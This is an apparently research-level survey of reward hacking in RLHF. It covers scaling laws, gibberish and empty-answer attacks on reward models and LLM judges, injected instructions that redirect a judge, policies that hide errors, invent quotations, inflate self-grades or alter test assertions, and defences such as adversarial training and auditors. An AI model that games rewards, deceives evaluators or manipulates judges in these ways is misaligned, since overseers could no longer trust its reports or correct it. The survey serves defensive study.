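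Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, β fell as the proxy grew, while α stayed roughly constant. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 2.5 and raises its height from 1.0 to 1.25. More preference data also produced higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Zhang and colleagues cite the study for the claim that overoptimisation gets worse as reward models and their training data grow, but it found the opposite.

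Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

The effect of the KL penalty is less settled. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had none. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given distance stayed the same and training settled at a shorter distance, much as if they had stopped it early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert's textbook instead states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance.

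The models in this study are small and old by current standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain is at most

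σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The data limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the top relevant response that someone compared, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit.

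In the experiments, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M) as the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000. Over that 500-fold increase, √(log M) grows by only about 40%. The data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M for the smallest proxy, but √(log M) fit better for the larger ones. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model, so their results do not show whether a policy that changes during training finds errors in responses that the fixed model would almost never produce.

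### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues searched for such errors. An attack model writes a response, and a fixed mapping turns it into gibberish by replacing each token with another. The reward model scores the gibberish, and GRPO trains the attack model on that score. The attack requires access only to the reward model's scores, not its weights.

They tried two mappings. One reads the attack model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary, so the same numbers stand for different pieces of text. The other shuffles a shared vocabulary at random. After training on 10,000 prompts, they tested each attack on 100 new prompts with eight responses per prompt. The table gives the average scores from two reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and the percentage of attack responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

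| Text being scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Attack with mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It scored the shuffled-vocabulary attack 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap would mean a rater had about four chances in a trillion of preferring the GPT-5 answer. Yet the attack text is a mix of code scraps and fragments of several languages, and any reader can see that it doesn't answer the question. The input contains enough information to judge the answer correctly, so the error lies entirely in how the reward model scores it.

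The low scores for random tokens show that the reward model does not score text highly just because it is unfamiliar. The shuffled-vocabulary attack also began with an average score of −18.15 and succeeded only after training. The errors can be very specific. When Zhang and colleagues cut the mismatched-vocabulary responses off at 1,792 of their 2,048 tokens, the average score from the Llama-based model fell from above 30 to about 7. Testing only shorter pieces of the same text would have missed the problem.

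An ordinary policy would have trouble reaching this text, because it starts by writing sentences, whereas the mapping made every sample gibberish from the first step. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the KL penalty. As a rough estimate, if the reference model gives each of 2,048 tokens a probability of one in 100,000 and the trained policy is nearly certain to write them, the log ratio is about 23,600. Even with β at 0.01, the penalty is 236 points, far more than the 26 points gained. The real figure could be much lower, because the gibberish repeats itself and a language model soon learns from the context to expect the next repetition. The study shows that the errors exist and that a dedicated search can find them, but it doesn't test whether ordinary RLHF would.

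### Judges that accept an empty answer

The shortest adversarial inputs are much easier to reach. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested language models that compare a policy's response with a reference answer and reply yes or no. The researchers replaced the response with one of ten near-empty strings, each a blank space, a single punctuation mark, or a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one.

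The judges had the question, the correct answer and an instruction to reject anything unclear or incomplete, so a competent judge would have rejected every string. On average across the ten strings and five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted a string 14.6% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Two large open models did far worse, with Qwen2.5-72B accepting 66.8% and Llama 3 70B 80.6%. On each model's worst combination of string and question set, GPT-4o's acceptance rate reached 53.6% and Claude's 57.7%.

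These rates varied with size in a more complicated way than in Gao and colleagues' work. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, was the hardest to fool, but it barely agreed with human judgements. The error rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response they are supposed to grade. In line with this, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

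Those judges are now dated. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges on 14 similar strings. The newest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially only one, although several older judges accepted many.

### What ordinary training finds

Zhao and colleagues began their study because a policy had found one of these errors without anyone looking for it. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and a KL coefficient of 0.01. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were the same stock opening phrase with no answer after it. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

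A KL penalty does little to stop a policy from writing such a short string. Even if the reference model would write exactly that phrase as its whole response only once in a million times, the log ratio for a policy that always writes it is 13.8. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.14, while a yes from the judge is worth 1. (The code in this run also rescaled the rewards, so the comparison is approximate.) Because the penalty adds up over tokens, it is a much better defence against long gibberish than against a short phrase.

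This was a single run, and Lyu and colleagues show that such a collapse is not inevitable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. They studied 14 patterns of empty answer, and only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the original policy matched any of them. In runs without added examples of the patterns, the policy exploited none of them within 300 training steps, even against judges that readily accepted several.

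To study what happens when a policy does sometimes produce the patterns, Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data. They then predicted which one the policy would exploit first from its *exposure*:

exposure = responses per step × chance the policy writes the pattern × chance the judge accepts it

Each training step used 256 responses. In a hypothetical case, the policy writes one pattern 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 80% of the time, which gives an exposure of about 2 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern, written 3% of the time and accepted 50% of the time, has an exposure of about 3.8. The policy should exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

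The prediction worked well. Among the main runs with added patterns, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only 6 of those runs. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also predicted exploitation poorly. The policy exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three hard-problem runs, but it exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

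No run on easy problems led to exploitation. Under GRPO's group normalisation, an accepted empty answer gains most when the honest attempts fail. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response has a normalised score of 2.47. If it accepts six, each accepted response gets only 0.54. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, as Lyu and colleagues do, which divides the squared deviations by one less than the group size.)

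The studies therefore support different claims about how a policy comes to exploit a reward model's errors:

| Evidence | Who or what searched for errors | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Ordinary optimisation against a proxy | None in most runs | Gold score rose, then fell |
| Zhang and colleagues | An attack model with altered tokens | None | Gibberish beat good answers |
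| Zhao and colleagues, string tests | The researchers | Not applicable | Many judges accepted empty answers |
| Zhao and colleagues, training run | An ordinary policy | 0.01 | The policy learned to give an empty answer |
| Lyu and colleagues, original policy | An ordinary policy | None | No exploitation in 300 steps |
| Lyu and colleagues, altered policy | A policy trained on examples of the patterns | None | Exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems |

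### A judge that obeys the text it grades

A language-model judge follows written instructions, so it can fail in a way that an ordinary reward model usually doesn't. It receives both the developers' criteria and the response as text, and if the response tells it to ignore those criteria and grade only for politeness, it may comply. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses optimisation to find text that steers a judge in this way. Such attacks are deliberate, and there is less evidence that ordinary training produces similar behaviour. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the patterns added to the fine-tuning data included text that imitated a system prompt, the block of instructions a developer gives a model. Both times, the policy first exploited another pattern that the judge accepted three times as often.

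The judge's weights stay frozen throughout, yet for that response it applies a different standard. Let J(c, x, y) be the score that the judge gives to response y to prompt x under criteria c. Suppose y consists of an answer a and an instruction s to use the criteria c′ instead. If the judge obeys completely, then

J( c, x, a + s ) = J( c′, x, a )

This equation is a good reason to call the failure reward function tampering. The right-hand side is the score the answer would get if someone had broken into the pipeline and rewritten the judge's prompt, which is part of the implemented reward function. It seems odd to call the rewrite tampering but the instruction a mere misreading when both have the same effect. The Super Mario bug, in which legal moves can set the score, is a precedent.

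On the other hand, the function from whole responses to scores has not changed. The judge would have given the same prompt and response the same score before training began, just as a reward model would have for a gibberish string. Every input also affects how a neural network processes it, so if a temporary change in processing counted as a new function, nearly every adversarial input would be function tampering. There is also no clear boundary between instructing a judge and swaying it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that emojis in a response can shift a judge's verdict without any instruction.

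The first step in the decision procedure is to check whether outputs changed the implemented reward function. An engineer can do this by scoring a few fixed responses before and after the judge processes the suspicious one. If the judge starts each call afresh, these scores will stay the same, apart from any randomness in the judge. The instruction affected only the response that contained it, so the function is intact. The second step is to check whether the input was sufficient for correct grading. It was, because a response has no authority over its own grading, and an ideal judge could ignore the instruction and grade the answer. Following the instruction is therefore an adversarial-input failure in this standard case.

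The result changes if the instruction affects how the judge scores other text. Suppose a judge grades four equally good responses in one conversation and would normally give each a 3. The first response contains an instruction to give the other three a 1, and the judge follows it. Under GRPO with the sample standard deviation, the first response's normalised score rises from 0 to 1.5, although its raw score is still 3. This is reward function tampering because the scoring of the other three has changed in a way the designers did not intend, without any change to their text. The same is true if the judge stores the instruction in a memory that it uses in later calls. The designers wanted each response to be scored on its own merits, even though one could define the function to take all four responses as a single input.

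In another variant, the developers sometimes add a note for the judge about a particular prompt, for instance that the reference answer is wrong and any careful attempt should pass. If the note appears as plain text alongside the response, with nothing to show who wrote it, the policy can write its own. An ideal judge knows that developers leave such notes but can't tell whether this one is genuine, so the input no longer determines the intended reward. A note used to be reliable evidence of what the developers wanted for that prompt, and the policy's forgery has made it unreliable. Under the procedure's last question, the forged note is therefore reward-input tampering.

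## When the output misreports facts the reward model cannot see

In reward-input tampering, the judge lacks a fact that decides how good the output is, and the output misleads it about that fact. The best-known example, from early work on RLHF, is a robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes such a case with a simulated robot. People compared pairs of short video clips of the robot, and their choices trained its reward model. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object. OpenAI responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

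By Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is input tampering only if the robot's behavior took the relationship between grasp and image outside its intended range. Blocking the view isn't enough, because any hand that grasps an object hides part of it. One could also object that the camera showed depth poorly from the start, so the robot only exploited an existing limitation.

A hypothetical example helps answer this objection. Suppose an honest policy grasps the object in 60% of clips, and a tenth of its failures happen to look like grasps. Of the clips that appear to show a grasp, 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.04), or 94%, show a real one. If the policy instead hovers in front of the object every time, the figure is zero. The camera shows depth equally poorly in both cases, but an apparent grasp is good evidence of a real one only under the honest policy. The designers could accept occasional misses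 that look like successes, but not a policy that produces them every time.

This classification assumes that the clips lacked the information needed to spot the trick. The white lines made depth easier to estimate, but a shadow, or an object that failed to move with the hand, may already have revealed the trick without them. In the experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which used the same method, clips lasted one or two seconds and contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison. If a perfect viewer could have spotted the trick in the clip, the people watching misjudged an input that contained enough information.

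How we classify the trick also depends on whom we count as the judge. For the person watching, the clip was a misleading input. But the person's choice then became training data for the reward model, so for the reward model the same trick was feedback tampering. This could happen during training because the method kept collecting comparisons as the robot learned. There was a good reason to keep collecting them, since reward models trained only on early clips of the video game Pong sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to endless rallies.

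### What training rewards when people see only part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF optimises when people judge an agent's behaviour from incomplete observations. Let s be the full sequence of states in an episode, G(s) its true value to the person, and o what the person sees of it. The person forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and values the episode at

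V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

The person then prefers observation o to o′ with probability σ( k · [ V(o) − V(o′) ] ), where k sets how consistently they pick the one that looks better. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that it compares apparent values.

Standard reward learning treats these choices as if the person had seen everything. Suppose each sequence of states s always produces the same observation, O(s). With unlimited comparisons, the learner recovers the apparent value G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), up to a constant. Policy training then maximises the average apparent value, J_obs, instead of the average true value, J, which the designers wanted.

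Lang and colleagues measure the person's errors in each direction:

E⁺(s) = max( 0, G_obs(s) − G(s) )

E⁻(s) = max( 0, G(s) − G_obs(s) )

E⁺ is the amount by which the person overestimates the episode, and E⁻ is the amount by which they underestimate it. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J, meaning that it corrects the person's low opinion of its work in a way that makes the work worse overall.

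Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal under J_obs but not under J with one that is optimal under J but not under J_obs. The policy that RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. We can see why from the identity

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The policy that RLHF favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the favoured policy must have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower J is called overjustification.

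In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to install CUDA, a package of Nvidia software, and can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Suppose installation succeeds half the time and, using invented values, a success is worth 4, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −4 and no attempt 0. Leaving errors visible is worth (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 on average, and hiding them is worth (4 − 4) / 2 = 0. But suppose a person who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. They value that log at −0.4, so hiding errors appears to be worth (4 − 0.4) / 2 = 1.8, and RLHF favours it. With these numbers, RLHF favours leaving errors visible only if the person thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above one half.

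Overjustification can arise when a successful installation is silent by default. Suppose a quiet success is worth 4 to the person, a success with a long, tedious log is worth 3, and never trying is worth 0. If the person sees no message and thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeded or never tried, they value the silence at 2. The agent therefore gets a higher reward in training by printing the log, though the person would be better off with a quiet success. This isn't input tampering, because the log is accurate and makes the input more informative.

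A person who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, so J_obs would equal J, but they still could not tell which silent logs came from runs with failures. The refitted reward model in the test-report example had the same limitation. Lang and colleagues also considered a learner that knows the person's beliefs and corrects for them. This may not be enough, because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the learner can infer only an average value for the two cases from the comparisons. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected learner found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

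Deceptive inflation covers more than input tampering. The belief B can be any probability distribution, so the theorem still holds if the person sees everything but misunderstands it. A gibberish answer that outscored a good one could count as deceptive inflation even though it hid nothing. Because the theorem doesn't show whether information was missing, an engineer has to apply the perfect-reader test separately.

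The model also assumes that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. Lang and colleagues leave direct reports out of their analysis, such as when a system that manages someone's investments tells them the value is rising when it isn't. Direct reports are the central case for a language model in RLHF, but the theorem can cover them if we count the written reply as part of the state.

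### People who had the evidence and a reward model that did not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its policies were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In separate runs, the researchers trained it against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and against one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models.

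In the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed its problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward stood in for human judgement because evaluators in a pilot study had often relied on a few simple tests of their own.

After training, 35 experienced readers judged answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew Python judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. In the table, the error rate is how often evaluators misjudged an output. The false positive rate is how often they accepted a wrong output, measured on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

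| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The student evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them and testing them slightly more. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, false positives rose far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the increase.

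In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. Neither reward model received the passage. The policy received a version cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, it lacked the information needed to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. In the replication, the trained policies gave the same letter almost every time. The researchers then reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave it and the policy the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

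The critics conclude that the missing text entirely explains the original reward hacking, but one of their runs counts against this. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The cuts explain why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or other parts of the original set-up must also have contributed to the decline in accuracy. The critics also did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. Wen and colleagues' figures are still evidence that their training made outputs more misleading, but they are weak evidence about what a well-built pipeline would do.

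Without the passage, even an ideal judge could not check a quotation in the policy's argument. The policy invented evidence before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the later ones convinced people more often. A plausible invented quotation counts as tampering with the reward model's input, provided the designers expected quotations to reflect the passage. The policy's habit of always choosing the same letter is different because the policy had rarely seen enough of the passage to know the answer, so its choice had already carried little information about the truth.

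The first author told the critics that the reward model was not given the passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information. Whether or not the omission was reasonable, it meant that the reward model did not have the same information as the people in the final evaluation.

Those people had the passage and could have looked for the quotation. But they had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so they had to take shortcuts. Reading that much at an ordinary pace would take around a quarter of an hour. Their mistakes still count as misjudgements of a sufficient input, because the perfect reader has unlimited time. The same invented quotation can therefore be input tampering against the reward model and, against a person, an ordinary deception that a careful reader could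 detect.

The programming evaluators also had all the information they needed, since the problem and the code determine whether a program is correct. In one case, a program passed all four of an evaluator's tests and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the original benchmark. Programs written after RLHF also tended to have fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made mistakes harder to find by reading. The two tests used in training are part of the reward function, because developers can run them on any program. A wrong program that passes them therefore exploits the function's bad design rather than a fact the reward model cannot see.

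### When the policy writes its own grade

The missing fact can also be the quality of the answer itself. Africa and Ting study a self-grading set-up in which the policy gives its own answer a grade between 0 and 1 and receives that grade as its reward.

Africa and Ting expect manipulation to win under three conditions: the agent can influence the measurement, it keeps that ability from round to round, and manipulation continues to earn more than honest work. Their proof that an optimal agent will always manipulate is short. Let r_task be the most that honest work can earn on any step, compared with the maximum reward of 1 for manipulation. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, manipulating every time is worth

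1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is the most any policy can earn. One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r_task + γ / (1 − γ). Working honestly for that one step therefore costs at least 1 − r_task. If honest work earns at most 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8, however much or little the agent values the future.

They tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They compared three arrangements. In the first, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the self-grade was the reward. For summaries, "accuracy" means overlap with a reference summary, so a score of 0.20 doesn't mean one summary in five was right.

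When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward reached about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external grading. On summaries, the average gap between self-grade and accuracy was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. More than half of the gap was therefore present even when inflated grades earned no reward, and Africa and Ting attribute that part to ordinary overconfidence. For film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward.

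Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat correct answers and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. But in their set-up, reward depends only on the grade, so a correct answer graded 1 receives the same reward as a wrong answer graded 1. This should lead to inflated grades but not necessarily lower accuracy, because once every answer gets full marks, the reward no longer pushes accuracy up or down. These were short runs on small models with a very simple form of manipulation, so they are limited evidence about larger systems.

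The classification depends on where the reward function begins. If the function merely reads the number the policy writes, then

R(g) = g

and its only input is the grade g. A perfect reader who sees "1" and nothing else has no idea whether the summary is any good. The function stays the same throughout training, while the relation between grade and quality breaks down, so this is reward-input tampering.

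If the designers have made the policy its own judge, the reward function includes the step that turns a summary into a grade. Training can then raise the grade of an identical summary, as it can with any judge that shares weights with the policy. This is reward function tampering. An engineer could check for this change by having the original and trained policies grade the same summaries. Higher grades from the trained policy would confirm that the grading had drifted, but both descriptions predict this.

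Whether this is function tampering or input tampering depends on the role the designers gave the grade. If they rely on the policy as a judge, function tampering is the better description, because the implemented reward function includes its judges and developers can run the grading step on any summary. If the grade is just a claim in the policy's reply, such as "I am 95% sure", and a fixed program converts it into a reward, input tampering fits better. Africa and Ting model the grade as an observation, so under their description it is an input.

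### Flattery, confidence and persuasion

Wen and colleagues note that people often approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and that a reward model trained on their choices inherits these weaknesses. Such answers could involve either kind of failure, so an engineer has to look at what the style conveys.

A confident tone normally suggests that the writer has good grounds for a claim. Suppose a policy reports what it found in a private database that the reward model cannot search. If it sounds confident when the records are clear and hesitant when they are not, its tone carries information about the records. Learning to sound confident every time removes that information, which makes it input tampering. But if the policy confidently states that 17 × 23 is 401, the output contains everything needed to work out that the answer is 391. A reward model that accepts the claim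 has misjudged a sufficient input.

Agreement with the user works similarly. Suppose users state opinions about the contents of the database and are right 70% of the time. If the policy agrees only when the records support the user, a judge who sees it agree can be certain that the user is right. If the policy always agrees, the judge can be only 70% confident. Praise such as "what a thoughtful question" usually conveys no hidden fact, so a reward model that gives extra points for it encodes the wrong preferences.

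Persuasion can also change how a rater judges later replies. If a reply convinces a rater that sources don't matter, and the rater stops checking them in later comparisons, the reply has corrupted the feedback for the next reward model. That would be feedback tampering if the designers did not intend such influence. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' emotions to collect more likes, and say that this would be reward tampering if the intended task is to show useful content. A reply cannot change how a frozen reward model scores later replies if the model scores each one separately, but the model can still overrate persuasive text because of what it learned from raters earlier.

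### Neglecting what nobody checks

A policy can also benefit when a fact is missing from the reward model's input, without misreporting that fact. Suppose a coding assistant's fixes sometimes use far too much memory, and nothing the reward model receives, including the assistant's replies, indicates memory use. Training then does not directly reward keeping memory use low. If the assistant stops trying to limit it, the input loses no information about memory use, because it never contained any.

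The intervention test leads to the same conclusion. If we changed only the program's memory use, the reward model's input would stay the same under both the intended policy and the negligent one. Memory use never affected the input, so the policy has gamed an existing blind spot. Lang and colleagues cite related work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on reward functions that leave out attributes people care about. They also mention recommendation systems, whose users can't give feedback on what the system never shows them.

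Neglect can still count as deceptive inflation under Lang and colleagues' definition. Suppose a clear reply is worth 5, careful memory use is worth 3, and raters assume that the assistant has used memory carefully. A policy that does both is worth 8 and appears to be worth 8. A second policy ignores memory and puts that effort into polishing the reply, raising the reply's value to 6. Raters then value the policy at 9, but its true value is only 6. Compared with the first policy, apparent value is 1 higher and overestimation is 3 higher, so both parts of the definition hold even though the reply contains no claim about memory.

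The failure becomes input tampering if the designers ask for a line on memory use and the policy learns to write "low" regardless of the measurement. The program may use as much memory as the negligent policy's program did, but the reward model's input now contains a line that should reflect the measurement and doesn't.

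## Choosing a remedy for each kind of failure

A developer who finds a policy earning undeserved reward can improve the reward model, give it more evidence, or protect the components that run and train it. The right remedy depends on the failure. If the text omits a fact the reward model needs, making the model better at judging text will not recover that fact. More evidence, even a perfect test log, will not fix a reward model that overrates gibberish.

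### Improving how the reward model reads

When the input is sufficient, a reward model can in principle learn the right score from the text alone. The most direct method is adversarial training, in which developers generate inputs that fool a model and train it on them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied several versions of it to reward models built on Llama 3. They damaged a response y, for instance by swapping words, replacing tokens with ones likely to raise the score, or inserting an unrelated sentence. They then penalised the reward model whenever the damaged version y′ scored higher than the original:

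penalty = w · max( 0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y) )²

where w sets the strength of the training. A combined version also disturbed the numerical vectors that represent the tokens.

They tested the results on 100 prompts for which every reward model already ranked a good response above three bad ones, editing each bad response for up to 512 steps to see whether it would outrank the good one. Typos and word swaps succeeded 93.3% of the time against the ordinary reward model and 62.7% of the time against the one with combined training. Plausible word replacements suggested by another language model still succeeded 97% of the time, though they took about 83 edits on average instead of 49. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another.

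Tamber and colleagues also ran RLHF with these reward models and used a language model to judge the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the policy trained against the medium-strength combined model won 46.1% of its comparisons with the policy trained against the ordinary model and lost 39.9%. With a coefficient of 0.01, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%. These margins are small but statistically significant, and the winning policies also stayed closer to the reference model. The most heavily trained reward model predicted ordinary preferences slightly worse than the ordinary model but produced a better policy, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to how well a reward model works when a policy is optimised against it. The judge was given only text, so it could have missed false reports, and it may share some of the reward models' weaknesses.

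Another approach edits the reward model without retraining it. In the notation of the features-as-input model, the score is v · h(x, y), a weighted sum of features. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected pairs in which a reward model preferred a flawed response to a good one. They averaged the change in features from good to flawed, scaled it to length one to get a direction d, and reduced the part of v that points along it:

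v_new = v − α · (v · d) · d

In an invented example, one feature tracks whether the answer is right and the other tracks polish, with weights of 1 and 0.5. A flawed answer scores 1 lower than a good one on the first feature and 3 higher on the second, so its total score is 0.5 higher. With an edit strength α of 1, the weights become 1.05 and 0.35 and the two answers tie. With α = 1.25, the weights become about 1.06 and 0.31, and the good answer scores 0.125 higher. An edit strength of 1 only cancels the average error, which may be why all eight strengths that Liu and colleagues selected were above 1.

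Liu and colleagues tested the edit on matched pairs in which the flawed response kept the length and structure of the good one but contained a planted fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. Across eight reward models, they report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted kinds of fault. (A plain average of the eight models' scores gives about 24.) Three of the eight did slightly worse on untargeted faults. They did not use the edited models in RLHF, so their results don't show whether a policy would simply switch to a different error.

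### Auditing, ensembles and the KL penalty

A policy keeps searching while it trains, so developers may want a defence that checks each response during training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained two models against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a language model that learns to earn high scores without being detected. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal features and estimates the probability, A, that a response is genuinely good. In a second stage, the researchers train an ordinary policy on

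gated reward = r(x, y) · A^γ

where γ sets how severely the Auditor's suspicion lowers the reward.

One experiment compared 500 good responses with 500 exploitative ones that had similarly high scores. The reward model's average scores were 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, these averages give gated rewards of about 0.72 and 0.04. The features therefore contained information that was missing from the final score, as one would expect of a misread input. The formula needs positive scores because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 raises it. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so developers have to set the scale before using the gate.

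The same study compares several defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate is how often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming includes hard-coding expected outputs and altering test assertions. The figures are percentages, except for helpfulness, which is a score.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out coding tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
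| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO without a defence | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor-gated reward | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty reduced both kinds of exploitation but also cost helpfulness, because it holds back good changes along with bad ones. The ensemble had a similar trade-off. Averaging removes only the errors that its members do not share. If each of n reward models has error variance σ² and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

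σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ) / n )

If reward models' errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models cuts the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share errors, such as overrating responses that agree with the user.

Among the policies trained with RLHF, the one with the Auditor-gated reward did best on every measure except helpfulness, where undefended PPO scored slightly higher. Beigi and colleagues ran these comparisons on their own method, using small models, and the Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses in each category. The Auditor also needs a reward model whose weights stay fixed and whose internal features developers can read. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor too while the policy trains, arguing that it has already faced a Hacker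 designed to evade it.

### Supplying the missing fact

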